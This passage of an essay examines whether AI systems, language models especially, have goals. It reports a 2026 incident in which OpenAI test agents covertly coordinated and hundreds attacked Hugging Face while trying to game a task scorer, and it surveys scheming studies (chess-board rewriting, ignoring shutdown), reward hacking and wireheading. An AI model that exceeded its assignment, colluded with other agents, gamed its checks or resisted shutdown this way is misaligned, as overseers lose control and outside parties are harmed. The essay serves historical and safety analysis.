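When Ted Chiang proposed the name "applied statistics", he was mostly worried about vocabulary. Gruber (2023), a technology blogger, quotes the Financial Times interview in which Chiang objected to words such as "learn", "understand" and "know", and to chatbots' use of "I". Chiang thought this shorthand encourages people, even those who know the systems well, to see sparks of sentience that aren't there. Haigh rejects the name as a description of most of AI's history, but he accepts in his Communications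 of the ACM column that most current systems model the statistical properties of large data sets.

Chiang returned to the subject in The Atlantic in June 2026, in an essay that Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes under the title "No, Artificial Intelligence is not Conscious". Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* summarises its main argument. A language model given the opening of a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write the dialogue, and nobody thinks it has created two conscious men. If the characters are instead "a helpful AI chatbot" and "a user", and a real person types the user's lines, Chiang says the chatbot is still exactly as fictional as the Caesar in the dialogue.

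That is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's remarks about its feelings as evidence that it has any. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a model has goals. A model that writes Caesar convincingly has to write sensible orders for him to give, and if someone read those orders over the radio to a real army, the soldiers would march where they were told, even though the general was fictional.

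In 2021 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string together pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender denies that "AI" names any coherent technology. Programs for predicting protein shapes, playing chess and matching photographs of faces are separate systems, and she thinks selling them under one label creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She describes a language model as a model of the distribution of word forms in text, which people run repeatedly to produce likely next words. On her account, those who test it then read the result as reasoning.

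Bender's warning has a precedent in ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1966. ELIZA used simple rules to swap pronouns and add stock phrases, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" In its best-known version it played a psychotherapist, a role that requires little knowledge of the world. Bender also points out that claims about a model's capabilities extrapolate from finite sets of test questions, and she considers such claims unsupported without a theory of how the system does better than chance. Her warning is strongest where a human reader supplies the meaning, as ELIZA's users did, and weaker where nobody has to interpret the output, for instance when a model writes a program that works when a computer runs it.

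Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook with Andrew Barto, considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The model's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive. Sutton also complained that nothing in the set-up defines the right thing to say, whereas in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward. He added that language models are never surprised, in the sense that they don't adjust after an unexpected reply.

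The first point agrees with the score MacDermott and colleagues proposed, which is 0 for any outcome a system cannot affect. But the point describes pre-training, when people have already written all the text. Elsewhere in the same conversation, Sutton described the next token as what the model should say, which makes it an action. This better describes a model in use, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and somebody may act on that token.

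### Characters in the text

Some researchers accept that the model only predicts text, and look for goals in the text it predicts, because people write to achieve something. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a network can infer from a piece of text what kind of person probably wrote it, and that this inference influences how it continues the text. The network observes only words, but Andreas surveys findings that the models of the time represented writers' intentions, beliefs and goals, though he calls the models error-prone.

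A network that keeps track of what the writer is after will have a lower loss than one that doesn't. Suppose that 70% of messages beginning "I'm calling from your bank's security team" come from bank staff and 30% from fraudsters. Bank staff go on to ask for the customer's PIN with probability 0.01, and fraudsters with probability 0.5. The best prediction for the probability of that request is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157. If the request comes, the probability that the writer is a fraudster rises to 0.15/0.157, or about 96%, and a good predictor will then assign high probability to continuations that serve the theft.

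The same network can also write the message. It picks the next words at random according to its probabilities, so about one time in six it will ask for the PIN, and from then on it will mostly continue as a fraudster would. Nothing in the network determines beforehand which of the two it will write as.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described this in an essay called *Simulators*, which compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to the things those laws act on. Physical laws have no goals, although people who have goals live in a world governed by them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, makes a similar distinction in theatrical terms. Talking about role-play lets us use ordinary words such as "belief" and "goal" for the character without mistaking the chatbot for a human being. The paper compares the model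 to a performer in improvised theatre, who keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the scene develops. This is a closer comparison than an actor who has studied a part in advance, since the model in the bank example still had two possible characters open.

This is compatible with what Chiang says about Caesar. As with the detective story, asking what the character wants often helps to predict the text, but how much it helps depends on how consistently the model plays the part. If one unlucky word can turn a bank clerk into a thief, the clerk's goals are a poor guide to what comes next. Companies train their models further so that they play one character, a helpful assistant, nearly all the time.

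### Training on results

Much of this further training is supervised learning on examples of good answers, which is behavioural cloning with words in place of steering angles. Engineers then usually add reinforcement learning. For problems in mathematics or programming, a typical round goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several complete answers, choosing tokens at random according to its probabilities.
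2. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known result, and gives it a reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers like those with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted model writes the answers for the next round.

The quantity that this procedure tries to increase is the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

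where x is the problem, y is a complete answer and R is its reward. In the loss for pre-training, the text came from people. Here the model itself produces y, so changing the weights changes which answers there are to score.

The two formulas can push the same network in different directions. Suppose 80% of people who write about 17 × 24 on the internet give an answer straight away, and 20% write out the steps first. Suppose also that the network gets the product right 30% of the time if it answers at once, and 90% if it writes out the steps. Pre-training pushes the network towards writing out the steps 20% of the time, because any other figure would predict the text worse. Its expected reward is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. If it always wrote out the steps, its expected reward would be 0.9, so reinforcement learning pushes it towards always doing so.

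The steps themselves bring no reward. They are worth writing only because they make a later reward more likely, just as the key in the corridor was worth fetching only because it opened the door.

Reinforcement learning answers one of Sutton's complaints, since the reward defines a right thing to say. Sutton more or less granted this when Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He replied that in mathematics they can have a goal, to find the proof, and that they are in some way given it. He regarded mathematics as a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. Even so, his reply limits his objection to certain kinds of training and tasks, so it no longer applies to language models as such.

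Bender's description also fits less well than it did. A model trained to always write out the steps predicts what people write about 17 × 24 less accurately than the model it started as. The words it rates as likely are those likely to earn a reward, and they may be rare in human text. The older description still explains a great deal about such a model, because pre-training supplies nearly all the material from which reinforcement learning selects, but it no longer describes what the model's probabilities represent.

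None of this shows that the model's goal is the reward. The agents that ran past the coin had also been rewarded for reaching it, but it turned out not to be their goal.

### Connecting the model to tools

A language-model agent needs one more component, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of commands it may use. The model writes text, which may include a command. The program carries out any command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

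Suppose a language model is asked to repair software that fails a test. The model writes a command to run the test and gets back an error message that mentions line 40. It then writes commands to open the file, change line 40, and run the test again. The test fails in a new way, so the model tries a different change. The network's weights have not changed, but the second attempt depends on the result of the first.

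| Situation | Who writes the text | What gets a score | What an output can affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | People | The probability of each next token | Nothing in the text |
| Reinforcement learning | The model, and its tools if it has any | The complete result | The rest of the attempt |
| Tool loop after training | The model, its tools and its users | Usually nothing | Later inputs, files, other computers |

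Sutton's statement that prediction doesn't change the world is no longer true of the system in the last row, even if the network inside it still only gives probabilities for tokens. The loop also meets Franklin and Graesser's condition that a system's actions should affect what it senses later, which their payroll program failed.

Sutton's point about surprise still partly holds. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes notice that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton wasn't persuaded, because for him learning requires a lasting change. The software-repairing model adapts to the error message during the task but retains nothing for the next one, unless the program keeps notes or engineers retrain the model. Animals do differ in this respect, but that is a stronger reason to doubt that such a system learns than to doubt that it has a goal, since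 a frozen policy in the corridor could also take the shorter route once it could see that the lock was gone.

Tools also have no bearing on whether a model is conscious, which was Chiang's question in 2026, or on whether it grasps meanings as a speaker does. People with the strictest views on those questions can accept everything in the table.

### How long a task the models can finish

When a system acts in a loop, its errors can compound, as they do in a program trained to copy a human driver. It can therefore finish long tasks only if its errors are very rare or it can correct them.

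METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the tasks can be. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and has language-model agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The number h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 320 minutes and β is 1, for example, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes, and at 20% of those that take 21 hours.

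METR first estimated in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

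An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and it doesn't necessarily spend 16 hours working on them. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, which much office work lacks. Most important here, the instructions supply the goal, so the figures measure how well a model can pursue an aim that someone has given it, not which aims it would pursue otherwise. But they make it hard to maintain that these systems merely produce one plausible word after another, with no connection between the early steps and the late ones.

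### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but many of them began to communicate. Hundreds then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were doing this.

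OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The first agents to look for a way to cheat were usually those whose task was impossible because of an unnoticed mistake in the test. In many transcripts, an agent recognised in its reasoning that the attack was outside its assignment and joined anyway.

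The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the program that scored the tasks worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal the solutions. Both explanations attributed a goal to the agents, and evidence could favor one over the other, which would not have been possible if talk of goals were only a manner of speaking.

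One detail is especially hard to describe without words like "believe". Within hours, the agents had found answers that the scoring program would have accepted. Instead of submitting them and stopping, they spent days looking for ways around a further check. They had concluded, wrongly as far as METR could tell, that the program would also check how they had found the answers. Predicting this behavior requires knowing what rule the agents believed was in force, since someone who knew only the task and the real scoring rule would have expected them to submit the answers.

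It is also harder to say whose goal it was because some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the other agents information. This might have surprised an observer who assumed that each agent pursued only its own score, but some of these agents had already concluded that the scorer would disqualify them, so they may have had little to lose. Nine of 30 sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

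This evidence has limits. The investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say those agents were often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. However, METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and it reports that OpenAI withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions without a note saying so. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those launched, so it would be much too broad to say that "the models" wanted to attack Hugging Face.

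### Lessons from ape language

A year earlier, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had warned against reading too much into evidence of this kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared studies of "scheming" in AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming when it secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend.

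The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such pairs would turn up by chance. Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and Nim's teachers, and found that the teachers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that asked for an orange over and over. Terrace's results ended most of the funding for this research.

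Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. GPT-4 is widely reported to have hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it, but it is less well known that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of chess, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, which could simply be bad moves. In other experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down. A model that sometimes ignores the instruction to shut down shows the same inconsistency as one that wavers between recommending two desserts, though the result sounds more alarming.

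Their last objection is to the vocabulary. A model, like an actor, can play many roles, and playing a gangster well doesn't reveal an actor's own desires or what he will do after the show.

Defenders of this research accept much of the criticism, especially that claims about how often a model will misbehave need control conditions. But they deny that every study needs them. If a company says that its model always follows certain rules, a single clear violation refutes the claim, however contrived the situation. They also argue that the comparison with the actor supports their view. If a model plays a character whose beliefs and desires explain what it does, then words for beliefs and desires are the right ones for the character, and most users deal with the character. They add that nobody can define strategic deception without such words, because deceiving people means trying to make them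 believe something the deceiver doesn't believe.

This second reply seems right about prediction, and stronger for agents with tools than for chatbots, because an agent with tools can have real effects while playing a character, unlike an actor who plays a gangster and fires blanks. The reply doesn't settle whether the character will be the same in the next conversation, which was the point of the objection. Only repeated measurements can settle that.

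Some of these criticisms don't apply to the July incident. Nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents into an attack, and the investigators counted what happened in a large body of records, whereas earlier studies had often relied on striking examples. But it was a single event without a control group. The agents' task was to break into software, so some of what they did was close to what OpenAI had asked for. A proper test would compare agents on possible and impossible tasks with everything else held equal. Summerfield and colleagues also warn that researchers who worry about dangerous AI may be prone to find it. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher in the METR team, was the lead author of one of the studies they criticise. The researchers' sympathies might have affected their account of the agents' motives, but not the finding that hundreds of agents attacked a real company.

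### Responsibility for what an agent does

Some critics also object on moral grounds to calling these systems agents. They describe AI agency as a myth that hides the people who build the systems and the often badly paid workers who prepare the data. Saying that an agent attacked Hugging Face, for example, may make it sound as though no person did anything wrong.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, accept nearly all of this objection but not its conclusion. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when its operators specify less about how it should reach a goal, when it affects the world more directly, without a person in between, when it acts more as if it were designed for a measurable objective, and when it plans further ahead. A search engine leaves the user to choose and read the papers for a literature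 review, while a system with more agency would produce the review from the topic alone. A factory robot may work for days without an operator and still have no agency in this sense, because it only does the one task its makers intended.

Under this definition, recognising agency in machines does not shift responsibility from people to machines. Chan and colleagues point out that courts can hold employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though employees are clearly agents. They also have a practical reason for keeping the word. Some writers on accountability claim that designers control what their programs do. People who believe this will not take precautions against systems that their makers don't control, and if they think machine agency is impossible, they can't notice when they are handing their own decisions over to machines.

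This is logically convincing, but there is little evidence about whether companies will use the word as an excuse anyway. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents mostly blamed developers for what AI robots did, but the robots were fictional and the respondents had nothing to gain from blaming the machine. The comparison with employment also shows what holding companies responsible would require. Employers answer for their staff because the law requires it, and because there are records of who hired whom and what they knew. In July 2026 OpenAI had built the models, started the tests and run the systems through which the agents communicated. Calling the attackers agents doesn't change those facts, and it raises the further question of why nobody at the company was watching them.

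## Did the statistical picture delay recognition of agency?

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose should make sure it is the one they really want. Machine learning researchers had no widely read account of that problem in their own terms until 2016. The causal claim is that the statistical picture caused much of this delay, because people who saw models as fitted functions could not take a machine's purposes seriously.

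If the statistical picture delayed recognition of agency, people who dismissed the warnings should have cited that picture, or something close to it, as their reason. Reinforcement learning researchers, who already spoke of agents and goals, should have taken the warnings more seriously than people who fitted classifiers. Researchers should have neglected the warnings more after machine learning turned to statistics.

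The last prediction is poorly supported. The programmers McDermott criticised in 1976 freely labelled parts of their programs GOAL, yet few AI researchers of that generation worked on Wiener's problem. People can evidently talk about a machine's goals without worrying about them. This makes the later evidence harder to interpret, because most of it concerns whether people saw a danger, and someone may accept that a machine has goals without expecting harm.

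### The happiness recogniser

Bill Hibbard, a visualisation researcher at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to make very intelligent machines safe. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected fixed laws of the kind Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He proposed building the machines' values in two stages:

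1. Build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewards their behaviour and unhappiness punishes it.

The first stage fits a function, and the second uses it as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers, noting that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

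Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thought the plan would be fatal. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an email in which Yudkowsky objected that vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy such a machine. It would appear to work only until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Yudkowsky later used a similar example, a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces, in a draft book chapter. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that this example relied on contradictory assumptions, because the machine had to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. He also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network.

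Yudkowsky defended his warning with a statistical argument. In *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he retells a story whose source he had never found. Researchers trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It classified another 100 photos perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second 100 photos hadn't exposed the mistake because they came from the same distribution as the training photos. Yudkowsky concluded that past success guarantees nothing once the i.i.d. assumption fails.

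Yudkowsky also counted the possibilities that examples leave open. A picture of four pixels, each black or white, can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those forms into smiles and everything else. If someone labels ten of the 16 pictures, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting them still fit every label. He used a picture 256 pixels on each side, for which there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ ways to sort the possible forms. Something other than the labels has to determine which way of sorting a machine learns, and that may not be the one people had in mind.

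In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that reinforcement learning is a problem to solve and not a particular algorithm, so an example about one network proved nothing. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if agreeing with them brought it reward. Yudkowsky told him he was "too hung up on reinforcement learning". Yudkowsky used "supervised" to mean learning from labelled examples, while Hibbard said he had used it for reinforcement learning in which an outside trainer supplies the rewards.

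Hibbard was right that a very capable machine could tell a smiley from a face, and Yudkowsky agreed. They disagreed about which of the two the machine would be rewarded for. In the 2001 design the recogniser was fixed, so whatever the machine learned later about people could not correct its reward. By 2004 Hibbard had abandoned the fixed recogniser and wanted one that kept learning from human agreement. This was an improvement, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine rewarded for agreement could build tiny loudspeakers that say "Yes!"

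Yudkowsky and Hibbard talked past each other, but not in the way we would expect if the statistical picture had delayed recognition of agency. Neither doubted that a machine could have goals. Hibbard used the language of agents and rewards to reassure people. Yudkowsky gave his warning in the language of samples and classifiers, and his statistical argument revealed a danger that Hibbard's talk of motives had hidden.

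But it revealed only part of the danger. Yudkowsky added that even a recogniser that classified every human face as Hibbard would could lead to disaster. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could force their faces into permanent smiles. Testing the recogniser on photographs would not reveal this, because the photographs don't include the faces the machine would later create.

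Hibbard later moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of such warnings, and by then he was affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Singularity Institute's new name. So he had come to accept the danger, though he still wanted machines to learn human values statistically. But neither man worked in mainstream machine learning, so their exchange is weak evidence of what people in that field thought.

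### Tools that give advice

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the clearest statement before 2013 of something like the fitted-function argument. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he wouldn't recommend donating to Yudkowsky's organisation. One of his objections was that it ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both kinds of program use the data they have to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains the result to a person, who decides what to do.

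Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver, who can ignore the advice. He wrote that saying such a program wants something is "a category error". Since nearly all software could work this way, he expected very intelligent software could too. The essay *Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of such tools with a program asked to prevent human suffering. The program finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and if it is a tool, it would leave the choice to us.

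Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, with contributions from his colleagues Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He noted that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. People notice the programs that display advice because those are the ones they look at.

Yudkowsky also argued that advice is a kind of action. In an example he took from a reader, a program scores its answers by whether the user gets rid of a disease cheaply. It tells the user that death is certain and imminent. The user commits suicide, so the disease is gone and no money was spent on treatment. Like the petrol forecaster who could lower her error by announcing zero, the program improves its score through people's reactions.

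Karnofsky's distinction still holds in a narrower form. If a route planner scores each road by its expected travel time, misleading the driver can't improve the score, because the score doesn't depend on what the driver believes. If it scores its messages by what drivers do afterwards, misleading them might improve the score, even if the planner only displays text. So the risk depends largely on how the program calculates its score. Restricting the program to displaying text gives only limited protection, and the restriction is easy to remove, as engineers later did when they connected language models to tools.

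Karnofsky's explanation of the experts' silence matters more to this history than his argument does. He assumed that computer scientists who ignored the Singularity Institute had strong reasons, and guessed that these concerned the difference between tools and agents. This guess is close to the causal claim, and he spent the next few years finding out whether it was true. He described the result in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document he posted online in 2016. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he was then running, summarized it on its blog.

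After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in these risks, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people. Karnofsky expected the experts to reject it, but many of its points were apparently new to them, and he didn't see a single AI or machine learning researcher use an argument like his own. He concluded that the distinction could hardly explain their earlier lack of interest.

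This seems to be the most direct test anyone has made of the causal claim, and the claim failed. But the test was informal. Karnofsky relied on conversations, friends' reports and published reviews, and he began after reinforcement learning had started to produce impressive results. People may also hold the assumption without stating it. For example, a researcher who thinks of models as curves might find a book about machine goals boring and never write down why. Karnofsky's friends in other technical fields had often found the idea of AI as a tool intuitive, so the assumption was at least common among people who knew software well.

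### The cherry on the cake

In December 2016, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake at a major machine learning conference. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* reports that most of the cake was unsupervised learning, the icing was supervised learning, and only the cherry was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act. Giving it such a small part may mean that one of the field's most influential researchers didn't take agents seriously.

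LeCun's slides from the following month, *A Path to AI* (2017), suggest otherwise. He ranked the three kinds of learning by how much information the machine has to predict. A reward supplies a few bits once in a while, human labels supply 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and the next frames of a video supply millions. (Naming one of 1,000 equally likely categories takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, while recording whether a game was won or lost takes one.) A network with a huge number of adjustable weights needs a lot of information to set them, and rewards alone provide it very slowly.

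The ranking is therefore about where knowledge comes from, not whether the trained system is an agent. In the same slides, LeCun defined an AI system as an agent with an objective, which acts in the world to minimise its expected long-term cost. Such an agent would simulate the consequences of its actions before choosing one. In the abstract of his 2016 talk, *Predictive Learning*, he also described predictive models as a necessary component of reinforcement learning.

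LeCun even included a plan for giving agents human values. One part of the objective would be a fixed safeguard, and the other would learn what human trainers wanted. He said that for once he agreed with Stuart Russell. He also denied that the cherry was a jab at reinforcement learning, which his own laboratory used, though he said its simpler forms worked in games but not really in the real world.

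LeCun (2019) still showed reinforcement learning as the cherry on the cake. Companies later trained language models in roughly the order the cake suggests, first to predict text and last with rewards. The analogy is good evidence that LeCun gave reinforcement learning a small role in acquiring knowledge, but almost no evidence that he thought machines couldn't have goals.

Reinforcement learning had low status for a simpler reason. For decades it "didn't really work", Hao (2019) writes in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. Domingos told her that "the supervised-learning people would make fun of the reinforcement-learning people". For the article, MIT Technology Review tracked the words in every abstract in the "artificial intelligence" section of the online archive arXiv up to 18 November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" gave way to words such as "data"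 and "performance" by the early 2000s, neural networks spread after 2012, and mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly in the last few years of the period.

Hao connects the sudden interest with AlphaGo's victory in October 2015 over Fan Hui, the European Go champion. (It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, the following March.) If she is right, researchers turned to reinforcement learning because it had started to win, and their views on what a model is had little influence. The abstracts can't prove this. The archive's AI section begins in 1993, contains only a fraction of the field's work, and excludes many machine learning papers, which have their own sections. Word counts also can't show whether a researcher who wrote "agent" meant it literally.

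### Early signs in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had seen agents pursue the wrong thing long before AlphaGo. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. They rewarded it for moving closer and didn't punish it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose the reward is one point per metre gained and the target is 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A loop that goes 40 metres towards the target and back earns 40 points per lap, so the cyclist does better by circling 26 times. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described this case in 1999 and worked out which extra rewards are safe. If the designers give each position s a value Φ(s), they can add

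$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing which policy is best. With γ = 1, a closed loop adds up to zero, because the cyclist loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

These researchers recognised that a learned agent could seek reward in a way its designers hadn't intended, but they treated this as a technical fault and repaired it. The simulated cyclist couldn't hurt anyone, and the designers could see it circling.

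By 2011 a few theorists had considered agents that might be harder to correct. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined one with a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its own observations. Hibbard summarised their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). A reinforcement learning agent will use the box, because with it the agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while without it the agent would earn less than 1 on average. Hibbard noted that this was not a complete proof. He also reported Daniel Dewey's argument that reinforcement learning agents would alter their surroundings to get rewards, whether or not this achieved what their designers wanted.

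This work used the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, but its agents were mathematical ideals. The best known was Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its observations and would need infinite computing power. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter accepted after some discussion that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later showed that Hibbard's own remedy for this problem could fail, because some goals would give an agent reason to deceive itself. Researchers working with real robots or data sets would have found little to test in these papers.

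In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five ways a machine learning system might do unintended harm, using an imaginary cleaning robot as their main example. The robot might knock over a vase because its reward doesn't mention vases, or disable its vision so that it sees no mess. It might behave badly when people are too busy to check its work, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. It might also apply habits it learned in one kind of building to another where they are dangerous.

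Few of these ideas were completely new. The robot that shuts its eyes is a version of the delusion box, and the new building raises the problem Yudkowsky had illustrated with the tanks. Amodei and colleagues connected these ideas to existing methods and proposed experiments that people could run. They used ordinary machine learning terms, so those terms had not prevented anyone from describing the problem. But their paper appeared months after AlphaGo's victories, when many researchers were newly interested in agents, so we can't tell from it whether an earlier paper of the same kind would have found readers.

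Some reinforcement learning researchers worried about these dangers earlier than others in machine learning. Shane Legg, who had studied under Hutter and helped found DeepMind, discussed them publicly before 2012, and Orseau worked on similar ideal agents. But these people come to mind because they wrote about the danger, which makes them a poor sample of their field. A fair comparison would require asking randomly chosen researchers from several branches of machine learning when they first took the problem seriously.

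### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought people might face both problems some day, but neither was close enough to work on.

Ng dismissed the danger because it was distant in time. He didn't call killer robots a confusion about what a function is, and his background probably gave him little reason to. He had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, used it to fly a helicopter, helped to analyse the circling cyclist, and worked with Russell on inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. His case suggests that familiarity with agents wasn't enough to make researchers worry.

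A survey suggests that many researchers shared his attitude. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published at the two main machine learning conferences the year before, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They showed some respondents Russell's argument that a system that optimises a quantity will often push everything that quantity leaves out to an extreme value. For example, if a factory's planner can divide ten units of money between output and safety, and its score counts only output, it will spend nothing on safety. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources to better achieve its objective.

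| Does this argument point at an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No, not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
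| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1% |

Someone who thought it confused to talk of a machine's goals would presumably choose one of the first two answers on the left, so at most about 30% of respondents could have rejected the argument for that reason, and many of them probably had other reasons. 63% thought the problem less valuable to work on than others, and more than half of those must have considered it at least moderately important. Ng's remark fits that combination of views well.

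These figures are limited evidence about earlier years. Only about a fifth of the people contacted took part, and they answered after AlphaGo and *Superintelligence* had appeared. The share who thought the problem wasn't real may have been much larger in 2006. The percentages also combine reinforcement learning researchers with everyone else, so they don't show whether those researchers answered differently. If the statistical picture did delay recognition of agency, people who mainly fitted classifiers should have been more likely than reinforcement learning researchers to say the problem wasn't real.

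### Rival explanations

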